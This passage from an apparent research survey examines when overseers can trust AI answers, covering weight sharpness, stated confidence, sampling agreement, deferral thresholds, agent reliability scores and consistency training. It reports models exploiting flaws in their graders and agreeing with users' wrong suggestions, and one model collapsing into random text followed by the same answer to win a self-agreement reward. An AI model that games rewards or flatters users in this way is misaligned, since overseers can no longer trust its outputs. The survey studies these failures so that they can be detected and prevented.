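In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy barely fell on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78% on the rarest kinds, such as the names of companies' chief executives. The ranking by frequency is approximate because it comes from an older OLMo model with different training data.

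Removing thousands of directions changes the model much more than a small nudge to its weights. Still, the result suggests that low average sharpness is a poor guide to the stability of rare facts, which an overseer is least likely to know already. It also suggests that testing individual answers could be useful, since adding noise to the weights might flag facts that the model stores weakly. But many of the facts that the edit destroyed were correct, so such a test would be better at predicting which answers will change than which are wrong.

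### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues argued in 2017 that sharpness may not describe a model's behaviour at all. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². A network with a = 1 and b = 1 and one with a = 10 and b = 0.1 both have zero loss and give the same output for every input. But the largest curvature at the minimum is a² + b², which is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second.

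The same trick works in many larger networks, by multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's weights by it. This can make a model that performs well arbitrarily sharp without changing any of its answers, so its calibration and its stability under rewording also stay the same.

One reply is to measure each nudge relative to the size of the weight it changes, as a variant of SAM called ASAM does. In the example, the relative curvature is 2 for both networks. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, offer another reply based on weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. With a weight decay coefficient λ of 0.01, the penalty ½λ(a² + b²) is 0.01 for the first network and 0.50 for the second, so training would favour the first. They also replace the largest curvature with a soft rank, which roughly counts the directions whose curvature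 is well above λ:

soft rank = sum over directions of curvature / (curvature + λ)

The example has one curved direction and one flat direction, so the soft rank is 0.995 for the first network and 0.9999 for the second. Rescaling hardly affects the soft rank.

Both replies support a version of sharpness, but not every measure called sharpness. Shoham and colleagues designed the soft rank to predict how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data, but it becomes unreliable when the model is very confident in its mistakes. They also cite experiments in which the largest curvature was sometimes higher in models that generalized better.

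The objection also applies to per-answer scores if the tester adds noise of a fixed size. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on both weights changes the second network's output about seven times as much as the first's, so its answers would look much more fragile even though they are identical. Rounding largely avoids this because its steps grow with the weights. Choosing the noise level by how much it raises the loss, as Shi and colleagues do, also helps, because a more sensitive network then receives less noise.

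### What an overseer can use today

Users with only chat or API access to a model cannot measure its sharpness or perturb its weights. If a developer says it used sharpness-aware training, that might be a reason to expect better calibration, but the evidence above comes mainly from image classifiers. Testing the model's calibration on the kinds of questions the overseer asks would be more informative.

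An overseer with access to the weights can use copies of the model to score answers, but this takes extra computation. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that four sampled copies take about 2.8 times as much as one ordinary run. Khan and T also tried using their scores to choose which questions to pass from the smaller Qwen3 model to the larger one. Once they accounted for the extra run, the entropy score, which doesn't need one, did better than either the 6-bit copy or the reordered options.

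Weight perturbation is more directly useful when the weights will actually change, as when a model is compressed. The 6-bit copy of Qwen3 0.6B was as accurate as the 8-bit copy (49.8% against 49.5%), but 15.8% of its answers were different. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was also nearly equal and 9.8% of the answers differed. So even if a compressed copy has the same benchmark score, it may not repeat answers that someone has already checked. Running both copies on the questions that matter measures how often the answers change. It doesn't show whether they would stay the same after a rewording or an objection, which none of these studies tested.

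## Whether stability or stated confidence should decide when to defer

An overseer who receives an answer can either defer, which means acting on it unchecked, or check it first. The better choice depends on the chance that the answer is wrong, the harm an error would do and the resources a check would take. A measure of stability or confidence helps only if it changes that choice.

### A rule for deferring

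Let p be the probability that an answer is right. If the overseer defers, the expected loss is 1 − p times the cost of an error. If the overseer checks, and the check always finds and corrects an error, the loss is just the cost of the check. The overseer should therefore defer when

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of a check

If an error costs 100 and a check costs 4, deferring is better whenever p is above 96%.

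In a hypothetical case, a model gives 1,000 answers, states 95% confidence in each and gets 950 right, so its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. The overseer rewords every question and finds that 800 answers are stable and 200 are not. The model is right on 97% of the stable answers and 87% of the unstable ones.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every answer | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
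| Defer on every answer | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Check only the unstable answers | 800 | 2,400 | 3,200 |

All 1,000 answers have the same stated confidence of 95%, just below the threshold, so an overseer using stated confidence alone can do no better than check them all. Stability splits the answers into one group above the threshold and one below it. Using this split saves 800 compared with checking everything, even though the overseer checks 174 right answers and acts on 24 wrong ones. Stability's AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones is only 0.67.

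The saving disappears if stable and unstable answers are equally accurate. If 95% of the answers in both groups were right, checking only the unstable ones would cost 4,800, more than checking every answer. A difference in flip rate helps with this decision only if it comes with a difference in accuracy.

The stability test can change the overseer's decision only when a check costs between 3 and 13. Below that range, the overseer should check the stable answers as well, and above it, even the unstable ones are not worth checking. When a check costs 4, the test saves 0.80 per answer, so the test itself has to cost less than that. If it takes ten extra model calls, each call has to cost less than 0.08, or 2% of the price of a check. That is easy when the check takes an hour of an expert's time and hard when each call is a long agent run.

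Real checks also miss errors. If a check finds only 80% of them, it is worth less to the overseer, and the threshold for deferring falls from 96% to 95%.

The overseer can estimate p only from a record of similar answers that someone has graded, so the 97% and 87% would have to come from there.

### Evidence of truth and assurance of behaviour

In this case stability is useful as evidence that an answer is right. It can also give assurance that a system will behave in use as it did in tests. Suppose a company tests two systems on the same 100 tasks, and each completes 90. The first fails the same ten tasks every time, while the second has a 10% chance of failing any task on any run. The company can give those ten tasks to people and rely on the first system for the rest. It can't do this with the second, which may fail tomorrow on a task it completed today. Rabanser and colleagues likewise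 point out that developers can debug and guard against failures on a fixed set of tasks. Even a stable wrong answer has some value for assurance, because testers can find it before users do.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) define reliability as this kind of assurance and propose that banks keep a profile of each AI agent they deploy. Each profile would contain a claim that the agent functions reliably at a given level of autonomy, in a given setting, for a given set of actions and under given controls. Each part of the claim would have tests that it could fail. A failed safety test would block the profile even if average performance was high. A model update, a new tool or wider access could void or narrow the claim. Because the profile describes a deployment at a certain time, it provides little information about whether any single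 output is true.

Several experiments in earlier sections provide evidence only about assurance, because the researchers began with answers they knew were right. Fastowski and colleagues raised the temperature on such answers, Xu and colleagues used them to test Neighbor-Consistency Belief, and Dutta and colleagues measured how often they collapsed under pressure. These experiments cannot show whether unstable answers are wrong more often. Farquhar and colleagues' tests of semantic entropy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tests of CCPS and Ding's tests of majority answers included both right and wrong answers, so they do provide evidence about truth.

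If a developer made every answer stable, even the wrong ones, tests would predict behaviour in use very well, but stability would no longer help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

### How the signals compare

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement between samples. They tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks. Each sample was a full chain of reasoning followed by an answer and a stated confidence. Agreement here means self-consistency. When there are several samples, stated confidence is the average over those that gave the majority answer. The combined score is the simple average of the two:

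combined score = ½ × agreement + ½ × average stated confidence

If two samples both answer B, with 80% and 90% confidence, agreement is 1, average stated confidence is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. The table gives AUROCs averaged over models and tasks.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
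| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between samples with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. This is probably partly because agreement between two samples can only be 1 or 0.5, which leaves most answers tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. The two signals were also least correlated with few samples. Their weights made little difference as long as both signals were included. Del and colleagues measured only ranking, so a score of 0.925 does not mean a 92.5% chance of being right.

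Stated confidence beat agreement on average, but at eight samples agreement did better on four of the 17 tasks, including law (0.668 against 0.594) and the AIME mathematics competition (0.900 against 0.817, from only 60 problems). For one of the models, agreement was worse at ranking answers when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. That fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

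Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, got the opposite order with three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered short factual questions from memory. Agreement clearly beat stated confidence there, and a measure based on token probability did at least as well as agreement. It uses H, the entropy of the 100 most likely tokens at the point where the answer's content begins:

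first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

If one token has all the probability, the score is 1. If two tokens have half each, H is 0.69 and the score is 0.85.

| Signal | Model calls | AUROC, PopQA | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 |
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11, plus a model to group the answers | 0.839 | 0.748 |

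First-token confidence beat agreement in meaning by a statistically reliable margin in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the safer conclusion is that they are about equal. Adding agreement to first-token confidence raised the AUROC by just 0.02 on average. For a short factual answer, then, one call gives most of the information that ten extra samples would, which makes sense because the samples are drawn from the same probabilities. First-token confidence alone is unlikely to work for a model that reasons before answering, because the first token of the answer depends on reasoning that might have gone differently. It is also unavailable when a provider hides token probabilities.

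These two studies differ in models, tasks and prompts, so they do not show why stated confidence did so much better in one than in the other. One possible reason is that a reasoning model has already tried several approaches by the time it rates its confidence.

Ding also compared signals on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the confidence intervals were too wide to rank the signals. Combining them by average rank gave a similar correlation, 0.30, but a lower expected calibration error (ECE), 0.13 compared with 0.30 for agreement alone. Some of that improvement probably comes from the scale, because average ranks centre on 0.5 and the model gets about half of these questions right. In a separate test, a system that used agreement to route questions between models did no better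 than sending every question to the mid-sized model.

A method called CoCoA combines token probability with agreement. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025), it penalizes an answer for having a low probability and for differing in meaning from the model's other samples. Earlier evaluations found that the combination could track correctness better than either signal alone, though it may require too much computation where speed is critical. The paper that introduced it, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), scores methods by how much quality improves as the least certain answers are removed, so its results cannot be compared directly with AUROC scores. Details can matter greatly: with Mistral 7B, eleven variants scored between 0.63 and 0.65 on TriviaQA, but between 0.31 and 0.94 on the GSM8K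 mathematics problems.

For forecasts, a model's stated probability is a better guide than how often its repeated answers agree. In a test described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models either stated the probability of an event or answered yes or no ten times, with the share of yeses taken as the probability. The repeated answers were significantly less accurate and cost more. A model that would state a probability of 70% may well answer yes all ten times, which would give an estimate of 100%.

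Reported AUROCs also depend on how researchers mark answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, scored GPT-3.5's answers from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with the reference answer. Token probability looked worse than the other signals when the cutoff for "correct" was below 0.2 and better than all of them when it was above 0.8. Sometimes the label on a score is misleading. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a score based on ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, against 0.554 for the model's stated confidence. But that score counts how many of the ten samples were correct, so computing it requires the answer key.

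None of these comparisons includes paraphrase agreement. The closest result is from Khan and T, who found that a single rerun with the answer options in a different order ranked answers better than entropy did. One method that chooses the threshold for deferring uses a similar measure, agreement across prompts with different examples, as its confidence score.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, studied AI judges that decide which of two responses is better. They wanted to accept a judge's verdict only when people would probably agree with it. To calculate their confidence score, Simulated Annotators, they ask the judge the same question five times and average the resulting probabilities. Each prompt contains five example verdicts representing a different human annotator. Confidence is low when different examples lead to different verdicts.

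With GPT-4-turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval, a set of chat responses, this score had an AUROC of 0.723, against 0.642 for the token probability from one prompt and 0.550 for stated confidence. When the researchers gave the example verdicts random labels, the AUROC was still 0.705, so most of the gain over token probability came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating people. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, random labels barely improved on token probability (0.734 against 0.731), while real labels raised the AUROC to 0.755.

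The threshold comes from a set of examples with human verdicts, usually 500:

1. Start with a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Count how many of the judge's verdicts pass the threshold and how many of those disagree with the human verdict.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, at 90% confidence, from these counts.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat. Keep the last threshold before the upper limit exceeds the target.

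In this invented example, the target is at most 10% disagreement.

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% |

The method would choose a threshold of 0.95. Choosing by the observed rate alone would lower it to 0.90 and increase the risk of missing the target. Jung and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 90% over the choice of examples, people will agree with at least 90% of the verdicts that pass.

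Across 1,000 random splits of the TL;DR data, the method met the 90% target in 90.8% of splits and accepted 55.7% of the verdicts. Accepting every verdict to which GPT-4 itself gave a probability of 0.9 or higher met the target in only 42% of splits. The full system starts with a cheap judge and passes a case to a stronger one when confidence is too low. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. With an 85% target on ChatArena, a set of real conversations, the system accepted 63.2% of cases and used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of the evaluations.

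Whether stability is worth measuring depends partly on cost. With five prompts per judge, the ChatArena run cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 about every case once. With one prompt, it cost 0.66 times as much and still accepted 60.9% of cases. The guarantee held both times. Using five prompts instead of one therefore raised coverage by 2.3 percentage points at more than four times the cost.

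The proof works for any score, so an overseer could use the same procedure with stated confidence, a flip rate or a combination of the two. With a weak score, the guarantee still holds but fewer answers pass. The share of answers that pass at the same guaranteed error rate is a fairer test of a score than its AUROC, because it measures how often the overseer can defer.

The guarantee assumes the marked examples are a random sample of the cases the judge will later evaluate. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by choosing the threshold on responses from some chatbots and applying it to responses from others. The judge still met the target in more than 90% of splits, with slightly lower coverage. A new subject, an updated model or users who argue back could change the cases much more. The guarantee also covers only agreement with humans, so an error that most people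 share would count as correct.

Another limit is that the guarantee covers the average of all accepted answers, while the deferral rule applies to each one. Suppose an overseer in the earlier invented case accepts the 800 stable answers and another 100 that are 93% right. The average error rate is 3.4%, which meets a target of 4%. But accepting each extra answer has an expected error cost of 7, while checking it would have cost 4. An overseer should therefore look at the accuracy of answers just above the threshold as well as the average.

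Such thresholds require many checked answers. If 97% of stable answers are right, an overseer needs to check roughly 700 of them to establish, at 90% confidence, that fewer than 4% are wrong. An overseer who begins by checking every answer can start deferring once enough have been checked.

### Agents

An AI agent's error may be a wrong refund or a deleted file, and checking afterwards is too late to prevent it. Repeating the task to see whether the result changes can also do damage, since running a refund request five times could send five refunds. Testers therefore measure an agent's stability in a simulated environment before it goes into use. This provides assurance about the agent in general more than evidence about any one result.

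Rabanser and colleagues use 12 metrics, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, for the 15 models described in the opening section. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, so even an agent that always fails gets the maximum score of 1. Five runs per task are too few for the score to reach 0. An agent with an even chance of success on every run would average 0.2, because by luck it would succeed, or fail, four or five times on some tasks.

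Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores for each agent. The table shows four of them, with calibration measured as 1 minus the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | AUROC of stated confidence | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Most reliable overall | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
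| Least consistent | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The least accurate agent is nearly as consistent as the best ones because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. Someone who used outcome consistency to decide which agent to trust would rank it above one that succeeds 71.1% of the time but has a consistency score of 0.71. The most accurate agent usually succeeds, but its stated confidence is almost useless for telling which tasks it got wrong.

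Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is reported separately because averaging could hide rare disasters. Overall reliability depends partly on accuracy, because the predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence scores 0.84 for predictability, while one that succeeds half the time and always states 50% scores 0.75, although neither agent's stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures.

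Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA's open-ended tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes them harder to audit even when the result is the same.

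The researchers also tested deferral by accepting only the tasks on which an agent was most confident and measuring whether accuracy improved. On GAIA, it improved modestly for most models. On τ-bench, most models did no better than random selection, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. With just 26 tasks, a small benefit would have been hard to detect. Still, an overseer should not assume that an agent's rating of its own work will show which results need checking.

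How much unpredictable failures matter depends on who sees the result first. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still be useful to a programmer who already reads every suggested change before accepting it. If the same agent acts alone, its failures reach customers.

### How people respond to inconsistent answers

Many overseers are people reading a screen, and they will not calculate expected losses. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one or more AI-written passages in reply to a question. When the passages contradicted each other, participants rated the AI as less capable but understood the information better. This improvement in understanding was larger for people who read two passages than for those who read three.

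*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people on contradictions within a single response. Participants relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. When the explanation was inconsistent, they relied less on the wrong answers.

Stated uncertainty can have a similar effect. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with a phrase like the one in the title, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right.

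These experiments suggest that people treat visible disagreement as a warning, so showing a second answer may help even if nobody computes a score. But when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, people see no disagreement, and the matching answers could make them trust the error more. An interface that displays agreement should therefore also show how often answers with that much agreement have been right.

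### Choosing a signal

Stated confidence takes almost no extra computation, because the model gives it with the first answer. In reasoning models, it ranked answers better than agreement among repeated answers did on most tasks. It can also express a probability such as 70%, which repeated yes-or-no answers cannot. It fails when nearly every answer gets the same high number, and it works poorly for choosing between two answers to the same question.

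An overseer can measure stability without relying on a model's stated confidence or having access to token probabilities. Stability is the better guide when a system will do the same task many times, because a test result then has to hold on later runs. As evidence that an answer is true, however, stability takes more computation to measure than stated confidence, and it doesn't reveal any error the model repeats.

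On the present evidence, an overseer who wants to know whether an answer is right should use both stability and stated confidence, and two samples give most of the benefit for reasoning models. The second sample is worth taking only at intermediate levels of stated confidence, where its result could change the decision. Suppose, as before, that deferring is better than checking when an answer is more than 96% likely to be right. If past answers with a stated confidence of 99% were right 99% of the time, and 97% of the time even when unstable, the overseer can defer to such answers without a second sample. If answers stated at 70% were right only 88% of the time even when stable, the overseer should go straight to checking.

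When errors are very expensive, neither stability nor stated confidence is enough to justify deferring. If an error costs 10,000 and a check still costs 4, deferring makes sense only when an answer is more than 99.96% likely to be correct. To show with 90% confidence that a group of answers meets that standard, an overseer would need about 5,800 marked answers without a single error. Until the overseer has that record, the rule is to check every answer.

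## Training a model to give stable answers

A developer, unlike an overseer, can try to make a model more stable. Consistency training gives a model the same question with and without a perturbation and penalizes it for responding differently. Sharpness-aware minimization and CalMO, described earlier, also train a model to withstand small changes, but to the weights or an image rather than the text of a question.

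One version uses two copies of the same model. The first copy is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed, and it reads only the plain question. The second copy reads the question with added context, such as a related passage, and training adjusts its weights to bring its answer probabilities closer to those of the frozen copy. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

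KL divergence = Σ P(y) × ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

Here P(y) is the probability that the frozen copy gives answer y, and Q(y) is the same probability for the trained copy. Suppose the frozen copy puts 90% on Canberra and 10% on Sydney. If a misleading passage lowers the trained copy's probability for Canberra to 30%, the divergence is 0.79. The divergence is 0.04 if the probability falls only to 80%, and 0 if it stays at 90%.

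This formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the method needs no labeled answers. But it preserves the model's errors as well as its knowledge. If the frozen copy had assigned 90% probability to Sydney, the same training would teach the other copy to answer Sydney whatever the passage contained.

### Structure-Aware Training

Xu and colleagues used this objective to make newly learned facts more stable. They first taught Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 100 facts it had got wrong, using reworded questions and answers. The frozen copy and the trained copy both started from this version. They then generated contexts for each fact, some with related information and some with general or noisy background text, and trained one copy to match the frozen one in all of them.

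They compared the result with two kinds of ordinary training on extra examples. Answer augmentation uses only the first stage, with paraphrases and stylistic variants of each question. Knowledge augmentation uses questions and answers based on supporting text. The stress tests used the false peers and misleading sources described in the section on pushback.

| | Original model | Answer augmentation | Knowledge augmentation | Structure-Aware Training |
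|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 4.8% | 92.4% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy under peer pressure | 8.2% | 20.1% | 31.0% | 58.1% |
| Accuracy with misleading sources | 4.6% | 41.6% | 35.7% | 63.0% |
| Average under stress | 6.4% | 30.9% | 33.4% | 60.6% |
| MMLU | 72.8% | 82.9% | 81.1% | 80.1% |
| GSM8K | 91.7% | 91.5% | 88.8% | 91.0% |

The paper reports that the method reduces brittleness by about 30% but does not define the figure. It may mean percentage points, since average accuracy under stress was 29.7 points higher than with answer augmentation and 27.2 points higher than with knowledge augmentation. The relative reduction in lost accuracy is larger. Under stress, accuracy fell by 61.5 points for the answer-augmented model and by 32.4 points for the Structure-Aware model, a 47% smaller drop. Compared with knowledge augmentation, the drop was 38% smaller.

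The final model scored 2.8 points lower on MMLU and half a point lower on GSM8K than the answer-augmented version it started from, but 7 points higher on MMLU than the original model. Learning 100 facts is unlikely to have raised the MMLU score that much, so the first stage may mainly have taught the model to answer in the expected format.

The gain under stress is too large to be explained by the researchers' choice of 100 facts, but they measured it in only one model. The Structure-Aware version also had an extra round of training, on contexts that weren't used to train the answer-augmented version. Comparing it with a version given ordinary training on the right answers in those same contexts would show how much the KL penalty contributes. The experiment also doesn't show whether the method would protect knowledge the model gained in its original training, because the model had only just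 learned the facts tested.

### Ignoring a user's wrong suggestion

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied consistency training to sycophancy, the tendency of models to adopt a user's opinion. They added a remark to multiple-choice questions in which the user preferred a wrong option, then compared two ways of teaching a model to ignore the remark.

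Chua and colleagues introduced the output-level method, which has the model answer the plain question and then trains it to write the same tokens when the remark is present. The activation-level method trains the model to have the same activations with and without the remark, by penalizing the squared distance between the two sets. Irpan and colleagues applied this penalty only to the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position was unstable.

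They first checked whether matching activations could work. When they copied the activations for the plain question into Gemma 2 2B as it read the version with the remark, the model avoided the user's suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. The table shows the training results, and each cell gives the figure before training, after output-level training and after activation-level training.

| Model | Avoided the wrong suggestion | Accuracy on plain MMLU |
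|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% / 62% / 64% | 61.0% / 61.6% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% / 80% / 82% | 76.9% / 78.7% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% / 74% / 73% | 65.9% / 66.0% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% / 80% / 80% | 81.4% / 82.3% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% / 89% / 87% | 90.3% / 89.1% / 87.8% |

The two methods did about equally well on the four Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the least room to improve, activation-level training did not clearly change sycophancy and lowered its MMLU score by 2.5 points. A model can reject the user's wrong suggestion without keeping its original answer, because it can switch to a different wrong answer.

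The target answers have to come from the model being trained. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90% to 66%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that the same two methods can make sycophancy worse. They trained open models to have a particular fault, then applied consistency training and measured the fault again. In models that exploited flaws in how their tasks were graded, activation-level training lowered the rate of exploitation by 55 percentage points on average, and output-level training lowered it by 49. In models that confirmed users' wrong arithmetic, activation-level training raised the rate of confirmation by 19 points and output-level training raised it by 10, although the 10-point increase was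 not statistically reliable.

The two studies are compatible, because consistency training extends whatever the model does on plain prompts to other prompts. Irpan and colleagues started with models whose plain answers were usually free of sycophancy, while the models in the second study were often sycophantic even on plain prompts. Africa and Mani propose that consistency training weakens faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens those that are already steady. Consistency may not be the whole explanation, since training the models on one of their own answers per prompt also made them exploit graders less.

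### Paraphrases chosen to expose weak facts

Training on paraphrases helps little if the paraphrases are too easy. Language models asked to reword a question often produce near-copies, and looser rewordings can change the meaning. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning but cause errors.

The paraphrase writer, based on Qwen2.5-3B, was trained with reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first stage, a paraphrase received a reward for keeping the question's meaning, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, and a further reward for differing from the writer's other paraphrases of the same question. In the second stage, another model answered paraphrases of questions it had answered correctly in their original wording. A paraphrase received no reward if it changed the meaning or if the model still answered correctly. Otherwise,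 the reward was larger when the answer contained a clearer factual error.

The researchers then tested the paraphrases on other models, again using only questions that each model had first answered correctly. The table gives results on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40% | 87% |
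| Qwen2.5 32B | 35% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 26% |

If GPT-5 had failed each of the five paraphrases independently 10% of the time, it would have failed at least one on about 41% of questions. It actually did so on 26%, which suggests that its failures were concentrated on certain facts. This is useful for training because those facts need the most practice.

These rates probably overestimate the effect of wording, because they don't subtract ordinary variation between runs. The paraphrase writer also had an incentive to change the meaning in ways the judge would miss. Yu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the generated paraphrases improved accuracy on reworded questions in a small test, which is more direct evidence that the method is useful for training.

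### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A frozen copy keeps a model close to its original answers. Reinforcement learning that rewards only agreement among the model's current answers lacks this constraint. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and gave a reward of 1 to every solution with the most common final answer and 0 to the rest.

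The method at first roughly doubled accuracy on new competition problems. With two of the three training sets, accuracy reached about the same level as with training on the correct answers. With the third and largest set, of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earns the full reward because all the samples match.

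*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two cases in which Qwen2.5-3B earned the full reward for a final answer that didn't match its reasoning. In the first, the model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the second, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

Voting can also do damage without this kind of collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the reward pushes the model's most likely answer to each question towards 100% probability, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model is trained on 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer in 80% of samples. On the other 30, it gives the right answer in 40% of samples and the same wrong answer in 60%. Its average accuracy is 68%. If training takes every majority to 100%, accuracy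 rises to 70%. But before training, an overseer could have identified the 30 wrong majority answers by their lower agreement. Afterwards, every answer has perfect agreement, so the AUROC of self-consistency falls from 1 to 0.5.

*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems. Agreement rose much faster with voting than with training on correct answers, but the extra agreement did not make the answers more accurate.

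The proof explains why a model becomes certain of each answer separately, but not why it would give the same answer to every question. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces this to the weights that all questions share. The theory starts with a single question that has two possible answers and three samples per update. If p is the probability of one of the answers, the average push on its logit is

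push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is 0.048 at p = 0.6, 0 at p = 0.5 and −0.048 at p = 0.4, so each question moves towards its own majority answer. However, some changes to the weights make the same answer slightly more likely on every question. With N training problems, each question gets only 1/N of the training signal, but a shared bias of this kind gets signal from all of them. Adding more problems therefore leaves each question undecided for longer, which gives the shared bias more time to grow and flip the question's majority answer.

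This matches earlier experiments that Ding cites, in which training was stable with up to 128 problems and failed consistently with 512 or more. In a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. Adding a reward for varied answers across the batch stopped the simplest form of collapse, but another shared direction took over and accuracy still suffered.

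Several remedies delay the problem. Shafayat and colleagues stopped training at the peak, which requires a small set of marked problems to find it. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased questions along with the originals, and its accuracy stayed stable in tests where accuracy under ordinary majority voting fell sharply. But a model that answered 0 to both wordings would still give matching answers, so rewording alone does not remove the incentive.

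Researchers disagree about how far such rewards can improve a model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that every reward based on a model's own confidence or agreement eventually fails, whatever the training settings, because it only amplifies the model's existing preferences. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace checked answers, focusing on whether the errors in the votes share a common component across a batch. If errors on different questions push the weights in unrelated directions, they can largely cancel out. Both this account and Ding's theory imply that the share of wrong votes alone cannot predict a collapse.

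### The case for making consistency a goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that many failures are invisible when developers score one answer at a time. A reply that agrees with a user may look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite view. They propose adding a term to the training objective that scores groups of related answers:

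objective = ordinary objective + λ × average consistency score

The score might be 0 if two answers are consistent and −1 if they contradict each other. The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. Pres and colleagues argue that this method is practical because checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing a correct one, so a language model can do much of the checking.

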